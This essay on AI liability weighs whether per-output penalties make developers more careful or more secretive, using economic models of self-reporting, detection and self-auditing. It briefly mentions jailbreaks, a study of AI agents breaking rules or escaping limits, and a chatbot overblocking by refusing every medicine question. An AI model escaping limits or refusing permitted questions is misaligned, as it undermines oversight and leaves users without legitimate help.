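# Do per-output penalties make AI developers more careful, or more secretive?

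## What a per-output penalty is, and what it might change

A per-output penalty charges an AI developer for each harmful output its system produces. It is one of several ways to make AI companies pay for harm. People disagree about whether companies would respond by preventing more harm or by reporting less of it.

Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 users the same harmful answer, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine, under a law that sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation. If each answer counts as one violation, the company owes $5 million. (The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses the same figure, but for missing protocols and notices rather than for each answer, and only people who suffered an actual injury can claim it.) Now suppose an engineer at the company finds the fault before anyone outside notices. The company can correct it, and can search its logs to learn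 how many people received the answer and whether the model makes similar mistakes about other medicines. It can also tell the regulator, the users, or nobody. The $5 million penalty affects all of these choices, but not all in the same direction.

### How it differs from other charges

What marks out a per-output penalty is that the total grows with the number of outputs. At 10,000 wrong answers the company would owe $10 million, so every day that the fault stays in place costs it more. Other charges work differently:

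- A fine for systemic failure punishes the underlying defect once, for instance the lack of any testing on medical doses, however many bad answers came of it.
- A fine set as a share of turnover depends on the size of the company. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite the ceiling in the EU's AI Act for prohibited practices: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
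- Ordinary damages compensate people for losses they can prove. If 40 of the 5,000 users followed the advice and lost $2,000 each, the company would owe $80,000.
- A penalty for silence is a fine for failing to report, or for reporting falsely. The company owes it separately from anything it owes for the harm.

The bill also depends on the rule about fault. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and someone whose blasting throws out rubble. Both must pay for the harm that results, even if they took reasonable precautions. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Care here means whatever a company spends or gives up to make harm less likely, such as safety staff, filters or a delayed release.

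In the dosage case, the company owes $5 million under strict liability, whatever testing it did. Under negligence it owes nothing if its testing met the legal standard, so a court will want to know what the company tested, what it found and who knew. That gives the company a reason to keep few records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes firms that suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and gives examples from cyber insurance. Moving from strict liability to negligence would not, on its own, make it safe for a company to keep written records.

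### Care, search and telling

"Careful" and "secretive" are loose words for how a company responds to a penalty. They don't distinguish between how much care it takes, how hard it looks for faults, and whether it tells anyone what it found. A firm's own search for violations or dangerous faults is called a self-audit. It can include searching logs or red-teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A company that never looks for faults will seem opaque although it is hiding nothing. A company can also be both careful and secretive if it looks hard for faults and fixes them but publishes none of what it finds.

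In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the law professors Arlen and Kraakman drew a similar distinction when considering how the law should hold firms liable for their employees' wrongdoing. They separate preventive measures, which reduce wrongdoing without changing the chance that the authorities catch the firm, from policing measures (monitoring, investigating and reporting), which raise that chance. They generally favour strict liability for prevention, because a firm knows its own operations better than a court does and will choose sensible precautions itself if the amount it expects to pay equals the harm.

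Arlen and Kraakman find that plain strict liability can discourage firms from monitoring for misconduct. Monitoring deters some misconduct, which saves the firm money, but it also exposes the firm to liability for the misconduct that happens anyway. If the exposure outweighs the saving, the firm does better by not monitoring at all. They prefer a high penalty that shrinks for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even those firms would pay something, because otherwise they would have too little reason to prevent harm or to limit a dangerous line of business.

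Their argument needs adjusting for AI. In their account, monitoring and reporting work partly because employees fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted, which a chatbot does not. A developer still gains from looking for faults, because it can fix the ones it finds. But an employer who reports a dishonest salesman may also deter other employees, and a developer who reports a fault to the authorities gets no such benefit. If anything, developers have a stronger reason to stay quiet than employers do.

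### What there is to disclose

Disclosure means telling a regulator or the public about a harm or a fault. Under a per-output penalty, some disclosures cost a company much more than others. An incident report admits that a harm happened, and if each harm carries a fixed penalty, the report comes close to stating what the company owes. Red-teaming results describe faults found in tests, often before anyone was harmed. They don't trigger a penalty by themselves, but they may later prove that the company knew about the faults. General safety documents include system cards, which developers publish alongside a new model to describe its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A system card can discuss the problem of wrong medical advice in detail without admitting to any violation.

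A developer could respond to a penalty by publishing longer system cards and fewer incident reports. Its transparency would then appear to improve if measured by the number of pages published.

In practice, companies often disclose a general type of risk without reporting specific incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. For about half of the incidents, companies disclosed the type of risk in their filings, but the companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In nearly nine out of ten cases where a company had warned of the risk both before and after an incident, the later warning added nothing about that risk. This is limited evidence of secrecy, because securities filings exist to inform investors, and a company as large as Alphabet may reasonably judge that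 one bad answer makes no difference to its shareholders. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish system cards but had no such filings to compare.

### Two expectations

The case for making developers pay for harm is that other people otherwise bear some of the cost. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil explains that an AI product can injure people who neither made nor bought it, and that its price does not reflect this risk. A penalty shifts this cost, which economists call an externality, to the developer. Suppose a filter costs $300,000 a year to run and stops 1,000 harmful answers. Without a penalty, the developer gains only some goodwill from it. If each harmful answer carries a $1,000 penalty, the filter saves the developer $1 million. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*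 (2024), Weil argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem" of the most advanced systems because it makes developers bear the cost of harm. Logue takes a similar view of physical harm from AI in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. He argues that making the enterprise pay can deter harm better than negligence liability and reward safer designs, provided, among other conditions, that consumers cannot realistically guard against the risk themselves and that insurers can cover what remains of it.

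Critics expect the money to go to lawyers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, and stresses that society relies heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on computer security. For years, most organisations didn't disclose ransomware attacks and similar incidents unless the law required it, because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. When insurers entered the market, they often brought in lawyers early to keep information out of later court cases, while defences against future attacks changed little. Schwarcz and Wolff think the same could easily happen with AI. Their forecast is based on a neighbouring field, where firms feared lawsuits in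 general rather than a fixed charge per event.

Industry makes the same prediction about itself. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children's chatbots, includes an objection from a coalition of trade associations that forcing companies to publish their internal risk analyses "could chill candor and invite litigation". The coalition wanted a lighter bill, so the warning is partly a bargaining position, but it also comes from people who know how company lawyers think.

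These expectations are compatible. The obvious response for the company in the dosage case is to correct the fault that night and say nothing. Correcting it keeps the penalty from growing past $5 million, and by staying silent the company may never have to pay it. Whether silence saves money depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that an unreported harm comes to light anyway, and on any penalty for silence.

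If only one harm in ten is detected, a company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes. Arlen and Kraakman's formula divides the harm by the probability of detection, so a $100 harm carries a $1,000 charge. This restores the company's incentive to take care, but it also makes the charge largest for the harms that are easiest to hide. A company that reports everything pays ten times the harm, unless the law gives it a discount for reporting. Such a discount is one kind of safe harbour, a rule that removes or reduces penalties for those who report or meet set conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version for firms that audit themselves systematically, disclose promptly and correct what they find. An audit privilege is a different protection, which keeps a firm's self-audit documents out of court.

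Some evidence also suggests that making companies pay for harm can lead them to disclose risks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures but only 2% of what they call social system harms, such as disinformation. A failed product can bring lawsuits and lost sales, while disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim. They conclude that companies disclose a risk once somebody can make them pay for it, but this is an inference because they observed the disclosures and not the costs. US securities law also already makes companies liable for misleading filings, so the pattern arose under a kind of penalty for silence.

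### Why a fall in reports is hard to read

Suppose a country's developers have 100 harmful incidents in a year and report 40 of them. A per-output penalty then takes effect, and the next year they report 20. There may have been 50 incidents, with the same share reported as before, or 100, with half the previous share reported. There could even have been 200, with one in ten reported. The regulator can't tell these cases apart from the number of reports alone. A rise would be no easier to interpret, since it could come from more harm, more users, better detection of incidents or greater honesty.

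Telling these apart requires a count that does not depend on companies' willingness to report. Public databases of AI incidents provide a partial count. Allmendinger and colleagues drew 9,001 incidents from three of them, covering January 2016 to September 2026. But the databases depend on press coverage, so they miss incidents that no journalist heard about and lean towards large companies in the English-speaking world. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or escaped limits, has a similar limitation. It covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and it does not estimate how often such incidents happen.

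### What other fields can and cannot show

AI law is too new to show by itself whether per-output penalties make developers more careful or more secretive. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect only on January 1, 2026 (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*), and by that summer the trade group TechNet was telling legislators that they had no empirical record from which to judge it. Factories, hospitals and websites have faced comparable charges and reporting duties for much longer, but they differ from AI developers in ways that affect how far their experience applies.

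Penalties per AI output differ from penalties per factory spill most plainly in scale. A factory may have a handful of spills to report in a year, while one fault in a chatbot repeats for everyone who asks the same question. At $1,000 each, a million bad answers would bring $1 billion in penalties. In arguing for strict liability, Arlen and Kraakman assume that the firm can pay, but once a developer owes more than it has, another harmful answer adds nothing to what it will pay.

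Users also hold copies of the evidence. The complaint over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, quotes his last exchange with ChatGPT. A developer cannot count on hiding a conversation that the user can save and publish, so harms of this kind may be much more likely to be detected than a discharge into a river at night. For other harms, the probability of detection may be close to zero. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware.

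Finally, many faults in AI systems have no dependable repair, whereas a factory can usually mend a leaking pipe. The Assembly Committee's analysis calls hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce, a persistent problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that jailbreaks, the techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, still exist after more than twenty years of research into such attacks. The paper finds in this an argument for strict liability, since developers might try harder, and an argument against it, since they are arguably trying already. A developer that cannot fix a fault at a reasonable cost can still pay the charge, keep quiet or withdraw the product. It can also have the chatbot refuse every question about medicines, including the many it would have answered correctly. This is overblocking, which means removing or refusing lawful content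 to avoid a penalty. It counts as care in the sense used here, because the developer gives something up to make harm less likely, but much of the burden falls on users who get no answer.

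## Models of whether a firm reports a harm it knows about

Economists usually model a firm's decision to report a harm as a choice between a penalty it will certainly pay if it reports and a larger one it may never pay if it stays silent.

The approach goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which treats fines as a cost of doing business. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) applies it to pollution. An inspector visits a factory with some probability and fines the owner for any violation. The owner obeys the rule if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the probability of a visit. With a one-in-ten chance of a visit and a $50,000 fine, the owner will spend up to $5,000 on compliance. Becker argued for heavy fines and rare checks because a $500,000 fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a visit would have the same effect with a tenth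 of the inspections.

### Adding the option to confess

The factory owner in this model cannot report a harm. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds that option. Someone who has caused a harm can report it and pay a sum r. If they don't report it, the authorities examine them with probability p, and if examined they pay a larger sum s. A person who minimizes expected cost reports if r is no more than ps.

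If the regulator sets r equal to ps, everyone who causes harm reports it, because Kaplow and Shavell assume that people tell the truth when the two options cost the same. Deterrence stays the same, because causing a harm still costs ps on average. The regulator also saves money, since it only has to examine the people who reported nothing. So heavy penalties don't have to make firms secretive, as long as the penalty for a reported harm is far enough below the penalty for a hidden one.

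Some American laws already penalise failing to report a harm separately from causing it. Kaplow and Shavell mentioned that failing to report a release of hazardous substances can bring a fine or prison, and that hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. But they thought that the discount for reporting oneself was often too small. They also suggested that some people underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realise that they have broken a rule, and that others know their own chance of being caught is low. An AI developer may well be in this last group, because it knows better than any regulator which of its harms leave a trace.

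More reporting also means more fines to collect. In Arun Malik's 1993 model of pollution, inspections are unreliable and fines are costly to impose. By Heyes's summary, the regulator in that model audits firms less often but punishes them more often when they must report. Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, explain why Malik thought the extra punishments might still cost little. A firm that admits a violation saves the regulator the work of proving it and is less likely to fight the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell work out when the savings on examinations cover the extra collection costs. If the regulator would otherwise have examined one firm in five, an examination must cost more than four times as much as collecting a fine. That condition may not hold for a developer that reports thousands of minor outputs one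 at a time.

### A charge for the harm and a penalty for silence

An invented example shows what happens when the charge for harm rises and nothing else changes. A developer owes a charge L for every harm that comes to light, whoever reveals it, plus a penalty for silence S if it had hidden the harm. The detection probability is p. Reporting costs L, and hiding costs p(L + S) on average, so the developer reports if L ≤ p(L + S). This rearranges to:

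L ≤ pS/(1 − p)

With p at 0.2 and S at $1 million, the threshold is $250,000.

| Charge L | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 | Report |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Equal |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | Hide |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | Hide |

At a charge of $100,000, the developer reports a harm and will spend up to $100,000 to prevent one. At $500,000, it hides the harm but will spend up to $300,000 to prevent it, so the higher charge makes it both more careful and more secretive. Care also increases more slowly once the charge passes the $250,000 threshold, because each extra dollar of the charge then adds only 20 cents to what the developer expects to pay, instead of a full dollar.

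A regulator can restore reporting while keeping the $500,000 charge by either doubling the penalty for silence to $2 million or raising the detection probability to one third. Hiding a harm would then cost the developer an expected $500,000 (0.2 × $2.5 million, or one third of $1.5 million), the same as reporting it. Either change also makes the developer more careful, because it now expects to pay $500,000 per harm instead of $300,000.

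Kaplow and Shavell propose a discount for reporting. The regulator charges $300,000 for a reported harm and leaves the total charge for a hidden one at $1.5 million. The developer then reports harms, and takes as much care as it did when it was hiding them. Cutting the charge to $250,000 for everyone would also lead the developer to report, but it would take less care.

Discounts work less well when harms are very hard to detect. If only one hidden harm in fifty comes to light, hiding costs $30,000 on average, so the developer will report only if the charge for reporting is $30,000 or less. A charge that low is close to an amnesty and gives the developer little reason to prevent the harm. The other option is to raise S, the penalty for silence. With the same odds of detection and a charge of $500,000, S would have to be $24.5 million.

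Some economists would go further and pay firms to report. According to ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), Peng Sun of Duke University found that the most efficient scheme offers rewards that decrease between inspections.

The models above assume that the developer already knows about the harm. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, consider firms that have to search for information. They find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from searching.

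### Incidents with many outputs

Under a per-output penalty, L grows with the number of harmful outputs. Suppose the charge is $1,000 per harmful output, while the penalty for silence stays at $1 million per incident and p stays at 0.2. The $250,000 threshold is then 250 outputs. The developer reports an incident of 100 outputs, because reporting costs $100,000 and hiding costs an expected $220,000. It hides the earlier dosage case of 5,000 wrong answers, because reporting costs $5 million and hiding costs an expected $1.2 million.

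So developers stop reporting the largest incidents first, and those are the ones a regulator most needs to know about. A developer has reason to report the dosage fault if it notices after 100 answers, but not if it notices after 5,000. If the charge rises to $5,000 per output, the cut-off falls to 50 outputs.

The obvious remedy is to make the penalty for silence grow with the number of outputs too. If the probability of detection is one in five, that penalty has to be four times the charge, or $4,000 for each unreported output. In the dosage case, it would be $20 million on top of the $5 million charge.

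A developer could also report the incident but understate its size. Kaplow and Shavell cover this in a version of their model with several levels of harm. In their best scheme, the authorities never examine people who report the worst harm, and most often examine those who report no harm. Suppose the largest possible incident carries a $5 million charge and a lying developer can be made to pay at most $20 million. To ensure that a developer with an incident of that size gains nothing by understating it, the regulator must check a quarter of the developers that report nothing and about a seventh of those that report an incident carrying a $2.5 million charge.

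### How the result depends on the assumptions

The example above assumes that large incidents are no easier to detect than small ones. For a chatbot this is often wrong, because every affected user has a copy of the conversation. If each harmful output has an independent one-in-2,000 chance of exposing the incident, the detection probability is about 5% for 100 outputs and 92% for 5,000. If the charge is still $1,000 per output and the penalty for silence is $1 million, the earlier result reverses, and the developer hides incidents of fewer than about 2,500 outputs and reports larger ones. If the chance per output is one in 1,000 or higher, it reports incidents of every size.

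Which incidents a developer has reason to hide should therefore depend on the kind of harm. When users can recognise and publish wrong answers, a per-output penalty mostly discourages the developer from reporting small incidents. When victims cannot trace the harm to an AI system, as with malware written with a chatbot's help, a thousand more cases may barely raise the chance of detection, so the developer has most reason to hide the largest incidents.

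The example also omits reputation. Customers may leave because the harm happened, however they learn of it, and the lost business then works like a higher charge. If news of a harm costs the developer $200,000 in lost business, a legal charge of $100,000 becomes a total of $300,000, which is above the threshold, so the developer hides the harm. If customers mind the cover-up more than the harm, the lost business works like a higher penalty for silence and favours reporting.

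Whistleblowers raise the detection probability. Suppose five employees know about a harm and each has a 5% chance of revealing it. If the chance of detection by other routes is still 20%, the overall probability is about 38%. This is more than the one third needed to make the developer report at a charge of $500,000, so it reports. It could also respond by telling fewer employees.

Firms can make detection less likely in other ways. A developer that hides harms at the $500,000 charge saves $150,000 per harm if it can halve the detection probability, perhaps by deleting its logs sooner. Heyes describes factories that build clean dummy areas to mislead inspectors, or buy surrounding land to keep monitoring equipment at a distance. In an earlier model, Heyes showed that heavier penalties or more frequent inspections can increase pollution by encouraging such spending, and recommended fewer but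 more thorough inspections. Firms may also spend money contesting fines. In a model by Nowell and Shogren that Heyes summarises, a higher fine can increase illegal dumping because it makes a legal fight more worthwhile.

Raising the penalty for silence beyond what the firm can pay also adds no deterrence. If a developer has only $1 million and a one-in-five chance of being caught, hiding a harm costs it at most $200,000 on average. It will therefore hide any harm that would bring a higher charge if reported, however large the official penalty for silence. Heyes cites evidence that large American companies have moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

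Finally, some firms apparently report harms even when hiding them would be more profitable, although the models assume that none do. Heyes reports that in economists' estimates of how reporting responds to enforcement, reporting doesn't fall to zero when enforcement does. Heyes warns that even a small group of honest firms can overturn standard conclusions, and mentions the economist Bruno Frey's argument that coercion makes people less willing to do what they might otherwise have done voluntarily. The thresholds above are therefore better read as showing the direction of the incentives than as predicting when a particular developer will hide a harm.

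### Reporting part of the harm

A firm can also report some harm and hide the rest. In *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987), a factory chooses how much to pollute and how much pollution to report. It pays a fine for the violation it reports. If the authorities discover more, it pays the rest of the fine for the violation and a further fine for under-reporting.

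If the fine per unit of excess pollution is constant, the factory pollutes the same amount over a wide range of penalties for under-reporting. It hides pollution until hiding one more unit would cost as much as admitting it, then reports the rest and pays the full fine on those units. One more unit of pollution therefore costs the factory the full fine, even if it hides a great deal. A developer in the same position would spend up to $1,000 to prevent an output that carries a $1,000 charge. How careful the developer is would depend on the charge, and how honestly it reports would depend on the penalty for silence and the chance of detection.

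Harford still finds a conflict between reducing pollution and getting firms to report it fully. A higher fine for the violation reduces both actual and reported pollution. With a constant fine per unit, reported pollution almost always falls more than actual pollution, so unreported pollution grows.

The result changes when an audit measures a proportion of the harm instead of an amount. Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2007), in *Regulation with Competing Objectives, Self-Reporting, and Imperfect Monitoring*, assume that a firm pays a charge α on each unit of emissions it reports. The regulator audits with probability p, and the firm pays a penalty β on each unreported unit that the audit reveals. Audits are inaccurate and can find anything from none of the emissions to more than the firm really produced. If F is the cumulative distribution of audit results as a share of true emissions, the firm's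 best choice is to report the share:

z* = F⁻¹(1 − α/(pβ))

The firm raises its reported share until reporting a little more would cost as much as the expected penalty it would avoid. The share falls as the charge rises, and increases with the penalty and the chance of an audit. Once α reaches pβ, the firm reports nothing.

Suppose audit results range from 0 to 200% of true emissions, with a symmetrical triangular distribution that peaks at 100%. Let pβ be 10, for example from a one-in-ten chance of an audit and a penalty of 100 per unit.

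| Charge per reported unit | Share the firm reports | Expected cost per unit emitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 8 | 63% | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0% | 10.0 |

The cost in the first row is higher than the charge because an audit may overstate what an honest firm emitted. Raising the charge from 5 to 8 gives the firm a much stronger reason to cut emissions but reduces the reported share by over a third. Raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 9% to the cost of emitting but eliminates the remaining reports.

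In the 2007 model and in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009), disclosed emissions do less damage than undisclosed ones because people can avoid them or clean them up. The best charge rises with the damage that emissions cause and falls with the damage that disclosure prevents. If disclosure prevents none of it, the regulator does best to set the charge so high that firms report nothing, and to rely on audits. If disclosure prevents nearly all of it, the regulator should charge almost nothing and audit rarely.

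The paper points out that the same conflict arises with dangerous products, and it applies to AI in much the same way. In the dosage case, a quick report could reach users before they take the medicine, which is an argument for keeping the charge on reported harms modest. If a chatbot has already insulted someone, a report can do little for that person, although it might help other developers find the same fault.

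The 2007 paper also shows why a regulator can't judge a firm by its report. A firm emits more and reports a smaller share of its emissions when audits tend to miss them, and does the reverse when audits tend to overstate them. Two firms with different emissions can therefore file identical reports.

### When a lower fine leads to more repairs

A heavy charge can even reduce compliance if firms only repair the faults they report. In *Truth or Consequences* (1996; a 1999 version appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics*), Livernois and McKenna set out to explain why so many firms comply with pollution standards when the expected penalties are low. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221.

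In Livernois and McKenna's model, as Heyes explains it, a factory has a machine that removes pollution but sometimes stops working, by accident or because someone switched it off. The factory is supposed to report this, and if it does, it must also pay to restart the machine. If the fine for having the machine off is heavy, factories don't report and more machines stay off. Livernois and McKenna conclude that, under plausible conditions, lowering this fine increases compliance. The cheapest way to hold total pollution to a given level is then to set the fine at zero and rely on the penalty for failing to report.

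Using the earlier figures, suppose a repair costs $200,000, the penalty for silence is $1 million, and a firm that hides a fault has a one-in-five chance of being caught and having to make the repair anyway. With no fine for the fault itself, reporting costs $200,000 and hiding has an expected cost of 0.2 × $1.2 million, or $240,000, so the firm reports the fault and repairs it. A $100,000 fine for the fault raises the cost of reporting to $300,000 but the expected cost of hiding to just $260,000, because a firm that hides the fault pays the fine only if caught. The firm then hides the fault, which has a four-in-five chance of going unrepaired.

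This argument holds only if the firm has no other good reason to make the repair, a report triggers a repair that the regulator can enforce, and the penalty for silence is large enough to bring in reports on its own. The first condition often fails for AI. The developer in the dosage case would correct the fault anyway, because the fix is cheap. The argument applies better to faults that are expensive to fix, where the remedy is to retrain a model or withdraw a profitable product. A developer that could keep such a fault secret might leave it in place, and a high charge for admitting the fault would make that more likely.

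### Too many reports

Most of the remedies so far penalize silence more heavily. This is safe enough when a firm is certain that a harm occurred, but it encourages a firm that only suspects harm to report everything.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) studies this problem in banking. American banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering. They can be fined for not reporting a transaction that prosecutors later prove was criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The government then decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report.

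If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor its transactions. If it is too high, the bank reports even transactions that look innocent, because a small chance of an enormous fine outweighs the cost of the paperwork. Investigators then learn no more from the reports than if the bank had filed none. As the fine rises, prosecutions increase at first and then fall back to their original level. At that point society is worse off than with no fine, because it also pays for the monitoring and the reports.

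AI developers could face a similar choice over users who seem to be planning a crime. Suppose a report costs $100 to prepare, and the authorities uncover one in ten of the real plots that a developer fails to report. If the fine for each missed plot is $100,000, the developer reports any conversation with at least a 1% chance of involving a real plot. If the fine is $10 million, that threshold falls to one in 10,000. Automated reporting would lower the threshold further by reducing the cost of each report.

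Takáts recommends lowering fines, giving banks with a good reporting record a period free from fines, and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example above, a $9,900 fee would bring the bar back to 1% even with the $10 million fine. Takáts also argues that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more serious crimes more closely anyway, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same reason to report. Lawmakers worried about AI catastrophes would probably want to raise the fine for more serious harms.

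The comparison with banks largely fits a developer that reports a user's plot, because Takáts treats banks as honest informants about other people's crimes. But a developer that reports harm done by its own product may also have to pay for that harm. It could then send the regulator many doubtful cases while hiding the serious ones it is sure about, particularly if the penalty for not reporting is heavy for doubtful cases but smaller than the charge for a large incident.

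Takáts finds American data that fit the theory. Fines by the US Treasury's financial crime agency for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national trends over a few years, and the period includes the attacks of September 11, 2001. Changes in prosecutors' priorities could have produced the same pattern.

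*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes over-reporting as serious enough to help explain why the United States and Europe moved from fixed reporting rules to a risk-based approach. A more detailed Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), gives some reason for optimism. It compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. But an inspector can criticise both careless and missing reports, so a heavier fine for missing reports might not work as well.

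## Models of whether a firm looks for harms it does not know about

A per-output penalty could give a developer a reason not to look for faults at all, even though it can only report or repair the faults it has found. Finding faults usually means paying people to look for them, and red-teaming leaves behind test prompts, transcripts, severity ratings and emails about whether to delay the launch. If a fault later hurts someone, these records can help a regulator prove the case, and jurors may hold them against the company. The employees who ran the tests may also talk.

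Polluting companies had the same complaint decades ago. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) quotes a commentator who called an internal audit a "prosecutorial road map". It also mentions that Colorado sought over $1 million from the Coors brewery for emissions that only the company's own review had uncovered. Companies had to search to know whether they were breaking the rules. Occidental Petroleum, for example, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four sites in Texas.

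### If looking doesn't make the firm easier to catch

Suppose a new model has a fault that will do $100,000 of harm. The developer doesn't know what the fault is, and has to find it before fixing it, with a search that costs $10,000. Half of such faults cost $40,000 to fix, and the other half cost $150,000, which is more than the harm they do.

Society does best when the developer searches, fixes the cheap faults and leaves the expensive ones. Fixing a cheap fault costs $40,000 and avoids $100,000 of harm, a gain of $60,000. Only half the faults are cheap, so the average gain is $30,000, or $20,000 after paying for the search.

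Now suppose the regulator detects half of all unfixed faults, whether or not the developer searched, and fines the developer $200,000 for each. A developer that doesn't search expects to pay $100,000. One that searches expects to pay $80,000: $10,000 for the search, $20,000 for repairs and $50,000 in fines for the faults it leaves. The developer therefore searches, because searching saves it $20,000, the same amount it saves society.

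Shavell (1992) analysed this case in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. In his model, searching doesn't affect the chance of a fine, and strict liability leads firms to search as much as they should. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) report in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that Shavell found the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether the court judges the decision to become informed or only the care that followed. In another 1992 article, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make people search too much, because those who meet the legal standard escape all liability.

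Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, a risk-averse firm may prefer not to learn how dangerous its activity is, even if the information is free. A firm that stays ignorant can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, while one that finds out may learn that its activity is more dangerous, and so more expensive to insure, than it had hoped. Firms can have this preference under either strict liability or negligence.

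### If looking does make the firm easier to catch

Pfaff and Sanchirico change one assumption by making the regulator more likely to detect an unfixed fault if the firm has searched for it. In the example, suppose the probability of detection stays at 0.5 if the developer searches but falls to 0.2 if it doesn't. With the fine still at $200,000, searching costs the developer $80,000, as before, but not searching now costs only $40,000, so the developer doesn't search.

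The developer has two reasons not to search for faults. First, a search makes the regulator more likely to catch the expensive faults that the developer would leave unfixed, which raises its fines by $30,000 on average. This is a cost to the developer but not to society, because the fines only transfer money. Second, the developer gains nothing from fixing a cheap fault, because it spends $40,000 to avoid an expected fine of $40,000, while society gains $60,000 from each such repair.

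The obvious response is a higher fine:

| Fine | Cost of searching | Cost of not searching | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | Doesn't look |
| $400,000 | $105,000 | $80,000 | Doesn't look |
| $525,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 | Either |
| $700,000 | $105,000 | $140,000 | Looks, and fixes everything |

When the fine is above $525,000, the developer does look, but a fine that high also leads it to make $150,000 repairs that prevent only $100,000 of harm. The search and repairs cost $105,000 on average, so society would be $5,000 better off if the developer never looked and the harm happened.

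If the developer cannot fix any of the faults it finds, no fine is high enough to make searching worthwhile. A search then costs $10,000 and raises the chance of paying the fine from 0.2 to 0.5. On average, searching leaves the developer $70,000 worse off if the fine is $200,000, and $220,000 worse off if it is $700,000.

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays nothing for faults that weren't worth fixing, so searching no longer exposes it to fines for them. This removes one of its two reasons for not looking. The other remains, because fixing a fault that is cheap to fix saves the developer no more than the repair costs. With a $200,000 fine, searching costs $30,000 (the search plus the average repair bill) and not searching costs $20,000, so the developer still doesn't look.

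Pfaff and Sanchirico set the negligence fine so that the expected fine after a search equals the harm. In this example, raising the fine above $300,000 would make the developer search without pushing it into wasteful repairs. But the court would have to know which faults were worth fixing, and hold the developer liable even for a fault that was cheap to fix but that it never found. If the court accepts ignorance as an excuse, a developer that doesn't search avoids the fine.

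### Charging more for not having looked

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose solving this with two fines. A developer that searched pays $200,000 for an unfixed fault, and one that didn't pays $500,000. The expected fine for an unfixed fault is then $100,000 either way, the same as the harm. Searching costs the developer $80,000 in total and not searching costs $100,000, so the developer searches, fixes the faults that are cheap to fix and leaves the expensive ones.

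The developer gets the lower fine even if it doesn't report or fix what it found, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy at the time required both. Pfaff and Sanchirico also contrast their scheme with criminal law, which usually punishes a firm more if it knew about a harm and did nothing.

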